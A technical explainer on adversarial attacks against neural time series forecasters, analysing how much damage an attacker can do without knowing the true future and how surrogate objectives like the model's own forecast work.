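# Adversarial attacks on time series forecasters when the true future is unknown

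## How a forecaster is attacked, and why the attacker lacks the answer

Time series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from its past ones. Grid operators forecast electricity demand to schedule power stations, and navigation services forecast traffic speeds to route drivers around jams. Neural networks now make many of these forecasts, but a small, carefully chosen change to their input can cause a large change in their output. Researchers first studied this weakness in image recognition. An adversarial attack on a forecaster exploits it by slightly altering the recent history that the model takes as input, which makes the forecast wrong.

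The attack methods also come from image recognition, and they usually push the model's output away from the correct answer. This suits forecasting poorly, because nobody, including the attacker, knows the correct answer when the forecast is made.

### A forecaster and its errors

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical set-up, in which forecasters take 96 past values and predict the next 48. On hourly data, such as the electricity-transformer records in its tests, this means predicting two days from the previous four.

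The forecaster $f$ takes the 96 past values $x$ and predicts the next 48, written $f(x)$. If the input has not been altered, $f(x)$ is the clean forecast. The true future $y$ is the 48 values that the sensors later record. Researchers also call $y$ the label, a word from classification, where it means the correct answer for an example. The clean error, $e = f(x) - y$, is the forecaster's error when there is no attack.

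Two averages turn those 48 errors into one number. With $H$ for the number of predicted steps, the mean squared error (MSE) and the mean absolute error (MAE) are

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f(x)_h - y_h\big)^2, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big|f(x)_h - y_h\big|.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) and mean squared error (MSE) react differently to a single large error. If a temperature forecast is off by 1 degree at each of 48 steps, both equal 1. If one of those errors grows to 7 degrees, the MAE rises to 1.125 while the MSE doubles to 2. An attacker trying to increase the MSE therefore gains a good deal from making a few predictions very wrong.

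### The standard attack

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, one small number for each past value, and the forecaster returns $f(x+\delta)$. The forecast shift $s = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$ is how far the output has moved. To find a damaging $\delta$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is a loss such as the MSE and $\varepsilon$ is the budget, a cap on the size of the perturbation. The most common cap is the max norm, $p=\infty$, under which no single value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This is training run backwards. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model to lower the loss; the attack holds the model fixed and adjusts the data to raise it.

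The cheapest way to get an approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each input value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient and moves each value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss.

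Take a toy forecaster that predicts the next temperature as $-0.2x_1 + 0.4x_2 + 0.8x_3$ from the last three readings. Readings of 20, 21 and 22 give a forecast of 22. Suppose the true value turns out to be 21, so that $e = 1$. The gradient of the squared error is $2e$ times the weights, or $(-0.4,\ 0.8,\ 1.6)$, with signs $(-,+,+)$. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the step is

$$-0.2(19.5) + 0.4(21.5) + 0.8(22.5) = 22.7,$$

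and the squared error goes from 1 to 2.89. Had the true value been 23, $e$ would have been $-1$ and all three signs would have flipped. The true value enters the sum in only one place, but the attacker cannot work out the signs without it.

In this example, changing each reading by half a degree moved the forecast by 0.7 degrees, more than the change to any single reading. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why this effect grows with input length. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With 96 inputs, an average weight of 0.05 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the output moves by 0.48, nearly five times the change to any one input. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same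 way.

Networks are not exactly linear, though, and the gradient at the original input can be a poor guide to what happens a distance $\varepsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard strong attack, replaces the one big step with many small ones:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}), y)\big)\Big).$$

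The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, takes a step of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. The projection $\Pi$ keeps the input within the budget. Under the max norm, it takes any value that differs from its original by more than $\varepsilon$ and moves it back to that limit. Many forecasting papers use the basic iterative method (BIM), which is the same loop without the random start.

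Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of digits and small photographs, so it does not automatically apply to forecasters, although the attack formulas do. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026) write out FGSM, BIM and PGD for forecasters in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*. The early adaptations they describe only replaced the image with a time series and the classification loss with the MSE.

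### What counts as small

A budget is meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, but researchers disagree about how to measure that. For electricity demand forecasts, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) allows a cap on the number of altered values, the average change or the largest change, depending on what the operator checks for. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) caps both the share of time steps altered and the change at each step. On a road network, the number of sensors also matters, because nobody can plausibly tamper with hundreds at once.

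*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) limits the attacker with a detector instead of a norm. The detector raises an alarm when a test statistic, such as one comparing incoming data with earlier predictions, crosses a threshold. The operator sets the threshold according to how many false alarms are tolerable, and the attacker may do anything that does not raise an alarm. Anand and Pappas argue that real attackers worry about detection rather than norms, which seems right, but this makes their budget harder to compare with those in other papers. Even among norm-based budgets, $\varepsilon$ is hard to interpret without knowing its units. Liu and colleagues set theirs at 2% of each dataset's mean, while Zhang's group scales its per-step cap by the variance of the input.

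### Who could alter the input

The most direct way to attack a forecaster is to tamper with the sensor that supplies its data. In April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with a weather device at Charles de Gaulle airport, after a trader on the betting site Polymarket won thousands of dollars from an odd temperature spike, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). Technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station, and the service then filed a complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Tampering was only suspected, and the apparent aim was to win a bet, not to mislead a forecaster, but a forecaster using that station's data would have received the same spike.

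An attacker can also tamper with a data feed without visiting the site. Chen and colleagues point out that a grid operator may guard its forecasting model closely yet take its temperature inputs from an online weather service, so their attacker alters only the temperatures. The third route is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker intercepts readings on their way to the forecaster and passes on altered ones.

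Some of these routes give an attacker more power than others. An attacker who warms a thermometer can change readings only as they happen, while one who intercepts data between the database and the forecaster can rewrite all 96 values just before the model reads them. Su and colleagues criticize most earlier work on this point. They argue that once a system has logged a reading, it is part of a fixed record and has to be the same in every window. A forecaster that runs every hour on a 96-hour window uses each measurement in 96 overlapping windows, and an attack computed afresh for each window will usually assign that measurement many different false values.

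### The label that does not exist yet

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can find the true label, the $y$ in the loss, by looking at the picture. A photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog" after the attack because the perturbation is too faint to change what the picture shows.

When a forecaster makes a prediction, the label is a measurement that nobody has taken yet. Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun call this the "temporal gap" in *Spatially Focused Attack against Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks* (2021) and illustrate it with road traffic. At 11:30 the sensors report current speeds, the attacker alters some of the readings, and the forecaster uses them to predict the speed at 11:35. The attacker needs the gradient of the loss, which compares the prediction with the actual speed at 11:35. A sensor will supply that speed five minutes later, but by the time the attacker can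 work out the ideal perturbation, drivers have already acted on the forecast. With 48 hourly predictions, the attacker would have to wait two days for the complete label.

*INTARG* (Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker on streaming power data who must act as readings arrive and so cannot wait to see the true future. The attacker also has only a recent stretch of data to work from.

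Researchers can easily overlook that an attacker lacks the true future value, because their experiments run on recorded data, where the 11:35 value is in the next row of the file. Using that value to build an attack and then presenting the attack as feasible at forecast time is label leakage. Using the true future can be legitimate for other purposes, as when Anand and Pappas include it in their objective to train a forecaster against the worst case.

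### Two kinds of knowledge

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their knowledge of the future, but the standard vocabulary blurs the two. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The taxonomy's "label limit" entry covers control over the labels of training examples, not knowledge of the true future.

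Forecasting papers use these terms differently. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) gives its white-box attacker both the model and the labels, and calls an attacker with the model but no labels grey-box. Zhang and colleagues use white-box to refer to access to the model alone, and their white-box attacker does not use the true future. The two papers' white-box results therefore assume different access to the labels. The 2025 study of language-model forecasters by Liu and colleagues avoids this confusion by listing each condition separately. Its attacker can query the model but has no access to the training data, the model's internals or the ground truth. In what follows, white-box means only that the attacker can compute the model's gradients, and black-box means that the attacker cannot. Whether the attacker has the labels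 is always stated separately.

The word "surrogate" is also ambiguous. A surrogate label is a series the attacker can compute now and use in place of $y$, the unknown future. A surrogate model replaces a forecaster whose internals are hidden. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Network-wide Multi-step Traffic State Prediction Models* (2021), the attacker sends traffic data to the hidden forecaster, records its predictions, trains a surrogate model on those input-prediction pairs, runs FGSM or BIM on the surrogate and feeds the altered inputs to the hidden forecaster. This relies on transfer, the tendency of models trained for the same task to have similar gradients. *GENADA* (2026), which deals with time series classifiers, recommends training the surrogate model on the target's own training set and, ideally, with a similar architecture, which is difficult for an outsider.

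Even a perfect surrogate model would not give the attacker the true future $y$. The surrogate supplies gradients, but computing them requires a loss that compares the forecast with some target. An attacker may therefore need both a surrogate model and a substitute for $y$, as in the black-box version of the 2022 traffic attack by Liu and colleagues. One network can provide both if the attacker uses its gradients and treats its forecast as the label.

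The attacker must still choose a surrogate objective, a loss to optimise in place of the error against the true future. Zhang and colleagues write several of the options as one formula, in which the attacker picks a reference series and either pushes the forecast away from it (an untargeted attack) or pulls the forecast towards it (a targeted attack). The attacker can push the forecast away from the model's own clean forecast, or pull it towards a series of the attacker's choosing, such as a falling trend where the clean forecast rises. The reference can also be a separate estimate of the future, as crude as the last observed value. A fourth family of objectives needs no reference series. The attacker drives the forecast up or down, choosing the direction by guessing whether the forecast is already too high or too low, or by deciding which kind of error would do harm.

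## What the true future adds to an attack

Any of these surrogate objectives can push a forecast far from its clean value, but this does not always make the forecast less accurate. If the clean forecast was too high, a downward push may bring it closer to the truth. An attacker who knows the true future never makes this mistake. The size of this advantage can be calculated, mostly from one identity.

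### Two ways an attack adds error

After an attack the forecast is $f(x)+s$, so its error is $e+s$. Squaring this gives

$$|e+s|^2 = |e|^2 + 2\,e\cdot s + |s|^2.$$

For a forecast of several steps, $|e|^2$ is the sum of the squared errors, and $e\cdot s$ is the sum of the error times the shift at each step. The forecaster makes the error $|e|^2$ even without the attack. The attack adds the shift term $|s|^2$ and the cross term $2\,e\cdot s$. The shift term is never negative, and anyone who can run the model can compute it from $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$. The cross term depends on the true future. It is positive when the attack pushes the forecast further in the direction it is already wrong, and negative when the attack pushes it the other way.

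In the toy temperature example, the attack moved the forecast from 22 to 22.7. With a true value of 21, the three terms sum to $1 + 1.4 + 0.49 = 2.89$. With a true value of 23, they sum to $1 - 1.4 + 0.49 = 0.09$, so the attack has made the forecast more accurate. If both values are equally likely and the attacker cannot tell which is coming, the average is $1 + 0.49 = 1.49$, because the cross terms cancel and leave only the clean error and the shift term.

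The same cancellation occurs whenever the direction of the shift is unrelated to the error. Theorists rely on it when they study random noise. For example, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) expands the squared error under noise into the same three terms for linear neural networks. The cross term depends on the noise only through its average effect on the output, which is zero when the noise averages to zero.

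Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, encountered the problem of a missing label in image colourisation, where a model adds colour to a grey photograph and nobody knows the right colours. Their objective starts with both added terms. They then assume that the model's output is close to the truth, which removes the cross term and leaves only the size of the shift to maximise. For a budget on the perturbation's Euclidean length, their solution is $\pm\varepsilon$ times a fixed vector. In their linear approximation both signs move the output equally far, so the attacker would need the label to choose between them.

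### How much damage survives without the label

If an attacker can move a one-step forecast up or down by $c$ and knows the true value, it always pushes the forecast away from that value. The squared error then rises from $e^2$ to $(|e|+c)^2$, where $e$ is the error before the attack. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves this formula for linear models, where $c$ is the attack budget multiplied by a norm of the weights. When the budget is measured in the max norm, the norm of the weights is the sum of their absolute values, so $c = 0.5 \times 1.4 = 0.7$ for the toy forecaster.

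*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives the perturbation that most increases a linear model's error under a Euclidean budget. This perturbation depends on the label only through the sign of the error. For example, an attacker on a one-step temperature forecast needs to know only whether the forecast is too high or too low, not tomorrow's actual temperature.

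Without that knowledge, the attacker is right half the time and the average squared error is $|e|^2 + c^2$. Set $|e| = 1$. For a shift of 0.2, squared error rises by 44% with the label ($1.2^2 = 1.44$) and by 4% on average without it. For a shift of 3, the rises are 1,500% and 900%. Dividing the damage done without the label by the damage done with it gives the share that the attacker keeps:

$$\frac{c^2}{2|e|c + c^2} = \frac{c}{2|e| + c}.$$

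Without the true future, an attacker keeps 9% of the damage for a shift of 0.2 and 60% for a shift of 3. The attacker keeps half the damage when the shift is twice the clean error.

The true future adds little to an attack that can shift the forecast by much more than the clean error, whatever the size of the perturbation. Ribeiro and Schön describe a linear model that combines many weak clues, in which the typical clean error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ with the number of inputs $m$, while the reach of a max-norm attack grows as $\sqrt{m}$. The ratio of shift to error therefore grows in proportion to $m$, and the true future becomes steadily less useful to the attacker.

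Ribeiro and Schön also show that the worst-case squared error of a linear model, averaged over the data, is between one and two times the sum of the clean squared error and $c^2$. They use this sum as a convenient approximation, but it is also the average squared error that an attacker achieves without the label, so knowing the label can at most double the squared error. It doubles when the shift $c$ equals the clean error. If both are 1, for example, the attacked squared error is 4 with the label and averages 2 without it.

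Real errors vary in size, which makes the label slightly less useful to an attacker. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, work out the average squared error under attack for a linear model whose inputs and label noise follow normal distributions. The cross term then contains the average size of the error, which is about 0.8 times the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE). With a clean MSE of 1, an attacker who has the label and shifts the forecast by 0.2 raises squared error by 36%, compared with 44% if all errors were the same size. Without the label, the increase is still 4%. All three of these regression papers study the worst case and give their attacker the label, so the comparison with an attacker who lacks it is this report's extension of their formulas.

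The share formula also suggests that the label matters more for longer forecasts, because errors grow with distance. In their 2022 traffic study, Liu and colleagues attacked forecasts at several horizons without using the labels. At five minutes the clean RMSE was 1.77 and the RMSE of the shift was 10.61; at an hour they were 4.02 and 9.70. If we treat these averages as a one-step case, the attacker keeps about 75% of the possible damage at five minutes and 55% at an hour. Their attack did raise error by a smaller proportion at an hour than at five minutes, although the decline was uneven. They suggest that a less accurate forecaster makes the label harder to estimate. A simpler cause is that the same shift is a smaller percentage of a larger clean error.

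### Absolute error

The label matters even more when the measure is absolute error. An attacker who knows the label can raise the error from $|e|$ to $|e|+c$, where $e$ is the clean error and $c$ is the size of the shift. An attacker who doesn't know it shifts the forecast toward the label half the time, which changes the error to the distance between $|e|$ and $c$. The average error is then the larger of $|e|$ and $c$, so it doesn't rise until the shift exceeds the clean error. Below that point, a shift toward the label lowers the error by as much as a shift away from it raises it.

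| Shift, for a clean error of 1 | Squared error, with label | Squared error, without | Absolute error, with label | Absolute error, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +44% | +4% | +20% | 0% |
| 1 | +300% | +100% | +100% | 0% |
| 3 | +1,500% | +900% | +300% | +200% |

In practice, the flat stretch is less flat because some clean errors are smaller than the shift. If errors follow a normal distribution, a shift of a fifth of the RMSE raises the MAE by about 2% when the attacker doesn't have the label and 25% when they do.

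This makes a small rise in MAE hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues score attacks by the relative rise in a normalised MAE. On a series of US births, UniTS, a forecaster pretrained on data from many fields, scored −0.01 under an attack that could only query the model, so its error fell very slightly. UniTS may have barely responded to the attack. Or its forecasts may have moved by less than their clean errors, in directions unrelated to those errors, which would also leave the MAE much the same. Measuring how far the forecasts moved would distinguish the two cases.

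### The value of a partial guess

An attacker without the label may still do better than a coin toss, for instance by checking whether recent forecasts came out too high. If the attacker guesses the sign of the error correctly with probability $q$, the expected squared error is

$$|e|^2 + 2|e|c\,(2q-1) + c^2.$$

The factor $2q-1$ is the proportion of right guesses minus the proportion of wrong ones. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for certainty. With $q = 0.6$, a clean error of 1 and a shift of 0.2, the average squared error is $1 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 1.12$. This 12% rise is three times the rise from a coin toss, but far below the 44% rise from certainty. Each further percentage point of accuracy adds 0.8 percentage points to the rise. The same guess raises absolute error by 4% on average, while a coin toss does not raise it.

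Guessing correctly matters much less when the shift is large. With a shift of 3, being right 60% of the time increases the rise in error from 900% to 1,020%. With a shift of 0.2, an attacker who is right less than 45% of the time makes the forecasts more accurate on average.

The formula assumes that the attacker is as likely to guess the sign of a large error correctly as that of a small one. Suppose instead that a forecaster is too high by 0.5 two-thirds of the time and too low by 1 the rest of the time. An attacker who always pushes the forecast up is right two-thirds of the time, but the cross term averages to zero because the errors are twice as large when the attacker is wrong. For squared error, the attacker has to predict the error's average value, and its most likely sign can be a poor substitute.

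### When the assumptions fail

The calculation without the label assumed an unbiased forecaster, equal reach in both directions and a single step.

An attacker can exploit a forecaster's bias without knowing the true future. If a forecaster's errors all have size 1 and 60% of its forecasts are too high, its average error is 0.2. Someone who knows this can push every forecast up and get the 12% rise above without knowing anything about the particular day. A forecaster with no overall bias can still be exploited if it forecasts too high on Mondays and too low on Fridays. If a forecaster always outputs the average of the possible futures given its input, its errors average to zero for every input, so no rule based on that input alone can produce a positive cross term on average. Real forecasters fall short of this, and an attacker may also know something that the forecaster does not.

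An attacker who doesn't know the true future also does better when they can push the forecast further in one direction than the other. Chen and colleagues search separately for perturbations that raise a demand forecast and perturbations that lower it, and the two searches may not move the forecast equally far. Suppose the attacker can push a forecast up by 0.3 but down by only 0.1, and the clean forecast is too high by 1 or too low by 1 equally often. If the attacker knows the true future, squared error rises by 45% on average. Without it, the attacker can push up every time, for an average rise of 9%. That is a fifth of the rise possible with the true future, compared with an eleventh when the attacker can push by 0.2 in both directions.

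Curvature in the model is one source of unequal reach, because a perturbation and its mirror image then do not produce equal and opposite shifts. Even a random choice between the two moves the forecast one way on average, so the cross term need not vanish for an individual forecast. It still cancels over many forecasts if the errors average to zero for every input. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) covers the equivalent problem for random input noise during training, where an extra term remains after averaging but vanishes if the model's output already matches the label.

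Forecasting many steps instead of one changes the calculation most, because the error then has a pattern as well as a sign. A 48-hour forecast might be too high overnight and too low in the afternoon, and the ideal attack would push the overnight values up and the afternoon values down. The cross term becomes $2|e||s|\rho$, where the alignment $\rho$ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how well the pattern of the shift matches that of the error. The one-step figures with the label correspond to $\rho = 1$, which an attacker can rarely reach because one small perturbation cannot control 48 outputs independently.

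In an extreme case, every attack shifts the forecast by the same pattern, and the attacker uses the label only to decide whether to add or subtract it. If the errors are equally likely to point in any direction in the 48-dimensional space, $\rho$ averages about 0.12. For a shift a fifth the size of the clean error, knowing the label then raises the damage from 4% to about 9%, far below 44%. Forecast errors often keep the same sign for many steps in a row, and a real attacker has more than one pattern to choose from, so I expect most cases to fall between 9% and 44%.

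For their traffic experiments, Liu and colleagues report the clean RMSE, the attacked RMSE and the RMSE of the shift, so $\rho$ can be calculated for real forecasts. On Los Angeles road sensors, the clean value was 11.84, the shift 6.68 and the attacked value 13.67. Subtracting the squares of the first two from the square of the third leaves a cross term of 2.0. Perfect alignment would have given 158, so $\rho$ is about 0.01. The same calculation for three forecasting models on Bay Area sensors gives 0.05, 0.003 and −0.05. None of these attacks used the labels, and in all four cases nearly all the damage came from the size of the shift. Where $\rho$ was negative, the direction of the shift slightly reduced the damage.

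## Using the model's own forecast as the label

In the traffic experiments, nearly all the damage came from the size of the forecast shift, which an attacker can measure without knowing the future. The most common surrogate objective maximises the shift and ignores everything else. It takes the clean forecast $f(x)$ as the surrogate label:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

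The attacker runs the forecaster once on the real readings, then searches for the small change to the readings that moves the forecast furthest from those first predictions. In their 2025 study of language-model forecasters, Liu and colleagues first write the objective with the true future, then substitute the model's own forecast, before moving on to a different objective. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (Balda et al., 2018) also defines attacks on regression models in general relative to the model's own prediction. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) applies the idea to networks that predict a number from an image, and requires the perturbation to move the output by at least a set amount.

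### Instability and error

Putting $f(x)$ in place of $y$ treats the clean forecast as if it were perfect. The clean error and the cross term both drop out of the squared error, which leaves $|s|^2$. The objective therefore measures how unstable the forecast is rather than how wrong it is. A forecaster with a small value can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that always predicts 20 degrees has a shift of zero under every attack.

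The same shift also increases an accurate forecaster's error by a larger proportion than a poor one's. Zhang and colleagues, who use this objective on pretrained forecasters, warn that it biases comparisons between models with different clean errors.

Meteorologists use the same objective to find which small errors in the measured state of the atmosphere would grow most, and call the solution the conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (Pu, Mu et al., 2026) computed it for 12 tropical cyclones using FuXi, a neural weather model. The paper searched for the small changes in initial winds and temperatures that would most alter the forecast around each storm five days later. These changes grew faster than random ones, both in FuXi and in a conventional physics-based model.

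The second result suggests that some of the sensitivity comes from the atmosphere rather than the neural network, so a forecaster that ignored such changes would be worse. The operator is still vulnerable, because falsifying readings does not change the real atmosphere, and even a perfect weather model would produce a false forecast from false readings.

Pu and colleagues describe their objective as a measure of forecast error, which is reasonable only if the clean forecast is close to what happens. They checked this for their storms and found that FuXi's five-day forecasts put the cyclones 272 km from their true positions on average, compared with 382 km for the European weather centre's operational forecasts. An attacker can't make this check at forecast time, but may know from past performance how large the clean errors tend to be.

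### Why the first step goes nowhere

To increase the shift, the attacker needs the gradient of the objective with respect to the perturbation:

$$\nabla_\delta \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|^2 = 2J^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a table with one row for each prediction and one column for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which that prediction changes as that input changes. A forecaster that predicts 48 values from 96 past values has a 48 × 96 Jacobian.

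Before any perturbation, $\delta = 0$ and the bracket is zero, so the gradient is zero. The objective is also at its minimum of zero. Moving the input in any direction the forecast is sensitive to would increase the objective, but the zero gradient doesn't identify those directions. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged. BIM starts from the same point and stays there however many steps it takes. Replacing the squared distance with the absolute distance doesn't help, because the absolute distance has no derivative at zero and standard software sets it to zero there.

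An attacker who knows the true future does not have this problem, because the gradient at the clean input is then $2J^\top e$, which is normally nonzero unless the forecast is already perfect. Attackers of image classifiers can usually avoid it too, by using the predicted class as the label. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 90%, the label "dog" corresponds to a probability of 100%, and the difference produces a nonzero gradient. A forecaster outputs the predicted values themselves, so the surrogate label equals the forecast exactly and the gradient is zero.

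A small linear forecaster shows the difficulty. Suppose it predicts the next value as 1.2 times the latest reading, minus 0.5 times the reading before, plus 0.2 times the one before that. If the attacker may change each reading by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst perturbation raises the latest reading, lowers the middle one and raises the oldest, each by the full 0.1. The forecast rises by

$$0.1 \times (1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.19.$$

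Reversing all three changes lowers the forecast by 0.19 and has the same objective score as the original perturbation. If the attacker picks each sign at random, the size of the shift is equally likely to be 0.19, 0.15, 0.09 or 0.05, with a root mean square of 0.13. The optimal attack is therefore about 1.4 times as strong as random changes. This ratio is modest because there are only three inputs. With 96 equally weighted inputs, it would be $\sqrt{96}$, or nearly 10.

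The gradient for this forecaster is $2s$ times the weights, where $s$ is the shift in the forecast so far. An attacker could find the worst perturbation from the weights alone, but the gradient is zero at the clean input because $s = 0$ there.

### Two ways to get moving

The simplest remedy is to start the attack from a randomly changed input. Suppose the random changes to the latest, middle and oldest readings are 0.03, 0.08 and −0.05. The forecast moves by $0.036 - 0.04 - 0.01 = -0.014$, and the gradient now has the signs $(-,+,-)$. A step of 0.1 in those directions, clipped to the budget, brings the changes to −0.07, 0.1 and −0.1 and the total shift in the forecast to −0.154. One more step brings the shift to −0.19, the largest fall the budget allows.

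The attack lowered the forecast only because the random start had lowered it slightly. Another start would have led to a rise of 0.19. PGD includes a random start by default, so it works with this objective, but FGSM and BIM need one added.

Balda and colleagues use this remedy in their image colourisation tests, shifting the input to a random nearby point before each gradient calculation. They attribute more than 10 decibels of the loss in output quality, or at least a tenfold rise in the MSE, to repeating these steps.

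The other remedy adds noise to the surrogate label rather than the input, as Liu and colleagues do in their 2022 traffic attack. If the noise is $\nu$, the gradient at the clean input becomes $-2J^\top\nu$. In the linear example, a surrogate label 0.01 above the clean forecast gives the signs $(-,+,-)$, and the attack pushes the forecast down, away from the label. A surrogate label 0.01 below the clean forecast would push it up. The noise starts the attack and then hardly matters, because the forecast soon shifts by much more than 0.01.

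In a forecast of many steps, the noisy label may be above the forecast at some hours and below it at others, so it gives the attack a pattern of rises and falls as well as an overall direction. This pattern contains no information about the true future. A random start and a noisy label both restore the gradient, but with either method the attacker still doesn't know which way the forecast is wrong.

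### The most sensitive direction

An attacker can also work out the best direction from the Jacobian. For a small perturbation, the shift is approximately $J\delta$, so the attacker wants to maximise

$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta.$$

Linear algebra splits any perturbation into components along perpendicular directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the right singular vectors of $J$. The forecaster stretches each component by its own factor, the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, so that

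$$\|J\delta\|^2 = \sigma_1^2 (v_1\cdot\delta)^2 + \sigma_2^2 (v_2\cdot\delta)^2 + \dots$$

Under a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the component with the largest factor. The solution is $\delta = \pm\varepsilon v_1$, which produces a shift of length $\varepsilon\sigma_1$. The sign is arbitrary because the components are squared.

To find $v_1$ by power iteration, the attacker starts with a random direction $d$, computes $J^\top J d$, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats with this as the new $d$. Each round multiplies the component along $v_1$ by $\sigma_1^2$ and the others by smaller factors, so the $v_1$ component comes to dominate.

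To see this in numbers, suppose the linear forecaster predicts a second step by treating its first prediction as the latest reading. The second prediction then has weights of 0.94, −0.4 and 0.24 on the original three readings, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & -0.5 & 0.2 \\ 0.94 & -0.4 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the attacker starts with a poor direction that changes only the oldest reading, $d = (0, 0, 1)$. This moves the two predictions by 0.2 and 0.24 per unit of change, a shift of length 0.31. Multiplying $(0.2, 0.24)$ by $J^\top$ gives $(0.466, -0.196, 0.098)$, which rescales to $(0.90, -0.38, 0.19)$. A unit change in this new direction shifts the predictions by a length of 1.68, which already equals $\sigma_1$ to two decimal places. With a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the attacker can move the first prediction by 0.13 and the second by 0.10. Starting from $(0, 0, -1)$ would give the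 same perturbation with every sign reversed.

One round was enough here because the second singular value is only 0.06. A forecaster with several similarly sensitive directions needs more rounds, although any mixture of those directions does nearly as much damage as the most sensitive one.

The attacker does not need to compute $J$ explicitly. At a tiny perturbation $\xi d$, the gradient of the objective is approximately $2\xi J^\top J d$, so one gradient calculation can replace one round of power iteration. A random start followed by gradient steps is therefore close to power iteration. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) proves that the two coincide for image classifiers if the perturbation is small enough for the network to stay linear and the step size grows without limit. In the paper's experiments, the perturbations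 from a ten-step attack aligned strongly with the leading singular vectors.

### Virtual adversarial training

This method came from classification, where researchers want to train models on both labelled and unlabelled images because labelled ones are expensive and unlabelled ones plentiful. One approach is to train the classifier to give the same answer when its input changes slightly. This works best with the small change that affects the answer most, but standard adversarial training needs the label to find that change.

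Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, use the classifier's current output as the label and call it a "virtual" label. Their objective is the distance between the class probabilities before and after the perturbation. The gradient of this distance is always zero at the clean input, so they use its curvature, which the Hessian describes. The most damaging direction is the Hessian's leading eigenvector, which they find by power iteration from a random start. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) had already described the same procedure. If the objective is instead the squared distance between forecasts, the Hessian at the clean input is $2J^\top J$, and its leading eigenvector is $v_1$.

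Miyato's group trained a classifier of handwritten digits with labels for only 100 images. Its test error was 6.81% when trained with random perturbations and 1.36% with virtual adversarial perturbations. They justify the virtual label by arguing that a model trained on many labelled examples should give outputs close to the truth. This argument is weak with only 100 labels, but the method still worked, probably because smoothing a classifier doesn't require its current answers to be right.

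An attacker wants the model to give wrong answers. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual for a library of attack software, includes the virtual adversarial method but notes that it is meant to make models smoother in training, not to cause misclassification.

Miyato's group also found that one round of power iteration was enough, whereas Roth and colleagues report that one round generally gives a poor approximation to the leading singular vector. The findings are compatible because Miyato's group judged the method by the accuracy of the trained classifier, which required only a rough estimate of the most sensitive direction, while Roth's group wanted protection against attackers who take many steps. An attacker on a forecaster has good reason to run more than one round.

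### Other budgets and larger changes

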